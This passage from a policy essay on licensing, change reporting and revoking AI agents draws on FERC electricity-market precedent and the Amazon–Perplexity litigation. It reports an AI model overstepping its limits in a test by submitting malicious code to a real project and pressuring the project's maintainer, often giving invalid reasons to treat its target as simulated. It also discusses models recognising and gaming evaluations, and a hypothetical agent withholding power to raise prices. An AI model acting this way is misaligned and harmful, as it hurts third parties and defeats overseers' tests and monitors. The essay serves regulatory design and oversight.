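If a new account costs $50 and an agent earns $2,000 from gaming the rules before anyone catches it, losing the account costs the company only 2.5 per cent of its gain, so the company must lose more than the account. The ban should also match the cause of the violation. If the model caused it, the ban should cover altered versions of the model, as emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act would. If the company told the agent to cheat, the ban should cover the company, its owners and any agent they deploy, because a different model would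 probably follow the same instructions.

### Changes that the holder must report

A power seller's status changes when it buys a plant or takes over someone else's. An AI agent's status can change in more ways, and a rule that treated every change alike would either overwhelm the regulator or miss the important ones. The table shows one possible way to divide them.

| Part of the agent | Example of a change | Suggested treatment |
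|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer replaces one version with the next | Test against the approved version before use; apply for a new review if it fails |
| Instructions | The agent's goal changes from covering costs to raising profit | Ask permission for new goals or looser limits; record other edits |
| Tools | The agent gains access to a bank account | Ask permission for any tool that can spend money or reach outsiders |
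| Permissions | Its spending limit rises from $1,000 to $5,000 | Ask permission once the total increase passes a set amount |
| Memory | The agent adds to its own notes every day | Keep dated copies and repeat the approval tests regularly |
| Setting | The company moves the agent to another department | Report before the move and begin again with tighter limits |

Increases in an agent's permissions need a cumulative limit, like the one FERC uses for generating capacity. Ten successive rises of 10 per cent turn a $1,000 limit into about $2,594, though no single rise looks important. Memory is the hardest part of an agent to regulate because it changes without anyone at the company deciding that it should. A company can't sensibly report every new note, but it can check whether the notes have altered the agent's behaviour.

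The deploying company can report a new model only if it knows about it. Many companies use a model through a supplier's servers and cannot see which version is running. The supplier might switch to a cheaper model, or store the same model's weights at lower precision to save computing power.

In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed a way to detect this. They sent the same prompts repeatedly to a service and to a reference copy of the model, then tested whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source. With an average of ten samples per prompt and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test detected the median alteration 77 per cent of the time. In summer 2024 they applied the test to commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models. Eleven of the 31 services gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had released.

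These error rates are good enough for screening but too high for sanctions. If a regulator tested 1,000 agents, 50 of which ran on an altered model, it would correctly flag about 39 of the 50 and mistakenly flag about 48 of the others. Repeating the test on those 87 with fresh samples would leave about 30 altered agents and two or three false alarms. Even a confirmed difference would not prove dishonesty, since a supplier might have changed a setting without realizing it mattered.

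The method also needs a reference copy, which the developer of a private model would have to deposit with a trusted laboratory. It covers only the prompts that the tester chooses, so a model altered only in how it bids during power shortages would pass a test of everyday questions. A supplier that recognized the test could also send those prompts to the approved version and everyone else's to the cheap one. To guard against this, a regulator could require suppliers to keep a signed record of which version answered each request, and let inspectors check a sample of the recorded answers against the stored weights.

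### Companies that tune for tests and models that recognize them

A company can game an approval test by training a model on the test questions, or by submitting a different version from the one it plans to use. These tricks resemble a defeat device, and investigators can look for evidence of them in emails and training records. A model may also behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". Tests often contain clues that they are tests, such as tidy files, invented names and an unrealistically easy opportunity to misbehave.

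In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one example from a test and one from real use, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test example as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing. Because the models were asked to make this judgment, these figures alone do not show that models notice tests unprompted and act on it, or that approval tests fail.

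An accident in July 2026 provided more direct evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says no harm resulted.

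Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether better information would have stopped it. They replayed the incident without any connection to the internet:

1. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted the malicious code, and had it summarized in the way that long-running agents normally summarize their earlier work.
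2. They edited the summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They made up to 16 such edits.
3. In some runs they let the model continue, with another program imitating the websites and tools it used. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it went on to attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

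This result also matters for deciding which changes a holder should report, because the amount of text changed is a poor guide to the effect. Sixteen factual additions to the model's notes made no difference to how often it attacked, while one added instruction cut attacks from 100 to 12 per cent of runs. The table therefore relies on repeated tests for changes to memory.

Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in conditions where they said, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. This finding depends partly on the wording of the question, as Järviniemi and colleagues saw clear evidence of a gap between words and actions in three models when they asked only whether the maintainer was real. Anthropic's own replays suggest wider differences between models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5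 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Both sets of replays started from a single incident. Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 varied hacking challenges in simulation, and found that other models made the same kind of attack as Mythos 5. All of these were hacking tests, so they don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. But the gap between words and actions means a regulator can't find out how an agent will act by asking it what would be right.

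### Approval when an agent may recognize the test

Evaluation awareness can distort results in either direction. Mythos 5 treated real people as simulated and attacked them, but models generally behave better when they suspect that a test is checking their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it recognized the simulation too often.

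A regulator can lose much of the assurance that testing provides if an agent recognizes the tests. Suppose an agent breaks the rules in 1 per cent of real tasks. If it behaves the same way in tests, it has only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 of them without a violation. If it instead recognizes 90 per cent of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only the other 30 can reveal violations, and its chance of a clean record rises to 74 per cent.

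Clean test results are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but violations are still strong evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour in tests even if the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. A model may also mistake a real situation for a simulation. Anthropic found four other incidents in which evaluators had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. If a test openly invited an attack on an imaginary person, however, a developer could reasonably object that the attack hurt nobody.

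More realistic tests would help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a set-up whose transcripts none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use, though later models may do better. Two other Claude models made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research when tested, but UK AISI could not rule out that awareness of the tests had affected the results.

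The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorization. It notes that the most worrying behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos Preview, emerged only during supervised use by Anthropic's staff. A regulator could begin by approving an agent for small sums and reversible actions, then widen the permission as records of real work accumulate. Inspectors should wait until the agent has finished its tasks before choosing which to examine, so that it cannot tell while working which ones they will check.

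The inspectors also need to judge what the agent did, regardless of the reasons it recorded. Depending on the model, 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which it attacked contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Mythos 5 often gave invalid grounds for treating its target as simulated. For example, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A monitoring program that accepted such explanations would have let the attack through.

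The company's penalty should depend on what it knew and whether it told the regulator. If it discovers that its agent behaves better in tests than in actual use and reports this, it has done nothing wrong, though the regulator may have to narrow the approval. If it knew and said nothing, it obtained the approval by deception, and revocation is appropriate.

### How a withdrawal takes effect

An agent can keep working after a regulator revokes its authority if other computers still accept its commands. Agents prove their identity with digital keys, so how long a revoked agent can keep working depends partly on how long its keys last. If keys expire every 15 minutes, and the server that renews them first checks a list of revoked agents, a revoked agent can act for at most another 15 minutes. If keys last 30 days, somebody has to find and cancel each one, including any that the agent has passed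 to other programs. With short-lived keys, however, a fault in the renewal server would also stop every agent whose authority is still valid.

A sudden stop can also do damage. If a payroll agent halts after paying 600 of 1,000 employees, whoever takes over might pay the 600 twice or miss the other 400. The grant should specify for each kind of task whether the agent finishes it, reverses it or hands it to a named person. An agent that is attacking somebody should not finish anything, so the regulator also needs the power to stop it at once, even if stopping it does some damage. Companies whose customers depend on an agent should have a tested replacement before they start using it, just as Victoria needed somebody ready to run its casino.

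*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a permit that computers could check automatically. Each permit would cover a particular deployment, described by its model, data, possible actions, human oversight, shutdown controls and intended use. Assessors would score the deployment from 0 to 100 on each of risk, alignment, externality (harm to third parties), control and auditability. The deployment would have to meet a minimum on every score, so good record-keeping could not make up for missing shutdown controls.

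A successful applicant would receive a signed certificate stating its scope, conditions and expiry date. The authority could suspend or revoke the certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators raised the standard. Hospitals, insurers and others could see any suspension or revocation in a public log. Saparning expects insurers to do much of the enforcement by refusing to cover uncertified systems.

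The proposal is a useful attempt to join permission, changes and withdrawal in a single document, and it rightly licenses a deployment instead of a model. But its decision rule treats risk scores backwards. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm, so a higher score is worse, yet the formula approves a deployment whose scores are all at or above the minimum. If the minimum were 70, a system with a risk score of 95 could pass and one with a score of 5 would fail. The externality score has the same fault. Reversing both scales would fix the formula.

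The safeguard against false evidence is a deeper weakness. The scheme would give each document a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. Saparning claims that mismatched hashes would expose fake audits, but they would expose only audits altered after submission. If an auditor invents the results before submitting them, the file will still match its hash. Gujarat's regulators could tell that auditors were inventing pollution readings only when somebody else repeated the measurements, and the same would be true here.

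Saparning would also have the system automatically suspend or revoke a certificate when a score falls below the minimum, and sets out no hearing or wind-down period. Suppose a hospital's triage agent needs an auditability score of 70 and slips from 70.2 to 69.8. It would lose its authority mid-shift over a difference that might be measurement error. A workable version would let a computer issue alerts but require a person to make any revocation, with reasons and a plan for the patients.

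### Amazon's attempt to exclude Perplexity's agent

Private companies already withdraw access from AI agents without following the procedures that bind a regulator. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop in a user's Amazon account when asked. Amazon tried to block the assistant by technical means and demanded that Perplexity stop, then sued in November 2025. Amazon complained, among other things, that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent.

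Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking. This raised the new question of whether an agent's actions count as "access" to a computer by the company that developed it (Ropes & Gray, *Tool or Intruder*, 2026). On 9 March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission even if the account's owner had agreed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The order barred Perplexity's agents from Amazon's protected systems and required the company to destroy the data it had obtained there (eWeek, *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*). The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold eight days later (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026), so it never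 had much effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the injunction aside. It held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers and that Perplexity, which had supplied the tool, had not. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to consider how this law applies to agents. Retail Insight Network reported that the judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and did not decide whether a company might be liable for its agent under other laws.

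Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*. A software industry group supported Amazon, saying the decision created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for what the agent does (brief summarized in MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left its ruling in place on 10 September.

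Amazon then changed its approach and relied on contract law in two moves on 20 and 21 September, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). It blocked Meta's assistant, Muse, and told users that an unauthorized agent violated the conditions they had agreed to. It also filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit. On 1 December the district judge dismissed part of the amended case but let Amazon's claims about Perplexity's assistant on iPhones and iPads go ahead, according to *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026). No court has yet decided whether those claims are right.

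The dispute shows that a shop can revoke an agent's access in practice only if it can tell the agent from a customer, whatever its conditions of use say. But requiring agents to identify themselves would also make it easy for a dominant shop to exclude competitors' agents. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalized recommendations, so it has commercial reasons to keep them out as well as security concerns. A law that required agents to identify themselves should also require large platforms to publish their reasons for blocking an agent and to apply the same conditions to their own agents.

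### Illustration: an agent that bids in an electricity market

The company and figures in this example are invented. Alder Power owns 600 megawatts of gas-fired capacity, 12 per cent of the 5,000 megawatts of uncommitted capacity in its market. FERC has given it market-based rate authority. Alder wants an AI agent built on another company's model to submit its hourly offers to the grid operator.

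Alder remains the holder and answers for every offer. The agent has its own key, so the grid operator can suspend it without closing the power stations. FERC adds several conditions to Alder's authority:

- The agent must offer all the capacity that the plants' sensors show to be available, and no more.
- It may not communicate with other sellers' agents or change its own instructions and limits.
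- Alder must keep each offer, the data behind it and a record of the model version for five years.
- A human trader must be able to take over within 15 minutes, using a simple program that offers power at cost.

Before approval, the agent produces offers for 500 past hours, which become the baseline for later versions.

| Change | What Alder must do |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model | Repeat the 500 hours; install the update if the offers stay within set limits of the original baseline |
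| Alder tells the agent to pursue higher profits | Get FERC's permission first |
| The agent gains control of maintenance dates | Get FERC's permission first, because it could now close a plant when prices are high |
| The agent's notes grow | Repeat a random part of the test each month |
| The agent starts bidding another owner's 500 megawatts | Report a change in status before it starts: Alder may now control 22 per cent of the market |

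The last change resembles Enron's partnerships, in which a service for a small utility turned into control of its power stations. A similar problem could arise without a partnership. If three other sellers of Alder's size bought the same agent, copies of it would bid for 48 per cent of the market, but FERC's screen would show four separate sellers with 12 per cent each. The copies might all learn to raise prices in the same way without communicating. FERC would need the developer to report how much capacity its model bids for in each market, because the sellers may not know.

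The main danger is that the agent learns to withhold electricity. Alder's plants cost $40 per megawatt-hour to run. If the agent offers all 600 megawatts in an hour when supply is tight, the price is $50 and Alder earns 600 × $10 = $6,000. If it falsely reports that 100 megawatts of capacity are out of service, the price rises to $65 and Alder earns 500 × $25 = $12,500. An agent told to maximize profit could discover this by trial and error, without anyone at Alder suggesting it.

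The grid operator's market monitor looks for this pattern. Alder's plants are normally out of service in 2 per cent of hours, so the monitor expects outages in about four of 200 tight hours. It finds them in 16. This is suspicious but not proof, since plants also fail more often when they run hard in hot weather, and a single fault can last many hours. The monitor sends an engineer, without warning, to inspect the next plant the agent reports as broken.

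It also has the agent bid for the same past hours twice, first as the owner of all 600 megawatts and then as the owner of only the 100-megawatt unit. An owner of only that unit gains nothing by withholding it, so if the agent withholds the unit only when it also owns the rest, it is probably trying to raise the price. Finding no such difference would be weaker evidence that the agent is behaving properly, because it might recognize the test.

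At $6,500 an hour, withholding in 200 hours brings Alder an extra $1.3 million a year. If its authority is worth $40 million, Alder needs to face at least a 3.25 per cent annual chance of revocation before the threat alone makes gaming unprofitable. FERC has rarely revoked a healthy company's authority, so it should not count on that threat. It could match the sanction to Alder's conduct:

| What happened | Sanction |
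|---|---|
| A sensor fault caused a false outage report, and Alder reported it | Alder repays any gain and fixes the sensor |
| The agent withheld power, and Alder found and reported it | FERC suspends the agent, and Alder repays the gain |
| Alder ignored warnings from the market monitor | FERC suspends Alder's market-based rate authority for six months and fines it |
| Alder hid a change, falsified records or brought a suspended agent back under another name | FERC revokes the authority |

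Suppose the engineer finds the plant in working order, and the records show that Alder had secretly changed the agent's instructions. After hearing Alder, FERC revokes its authority, and the withdrawal takes place in stages so that customers do not lose 600 megawatts:

1. The grid operator cancels the agent's key. Offers that it has not yet accepted lapse.
2. Offers that it has already accepted stand, and Alder's staff run the plants to honour them.
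3. For later hours, the simple program offers all the available power at $40, and FERC limits Alder to a cost-based rate.
4. Customers with longer contracts choose whether to keep them.
5. Alder preserves the model version, instructions, notes and records for investigators, but may not connect a copy to the market.

If Alder applies to get its authority back, FERC can test a new agent in the live market. Every hour, the agent and the simple program would both prepare offers, and the grid operator would then choose at random which to use. Neither Alder nor the agent would know in advance which hours would count, whereas Boeing knew which weeks were its own.
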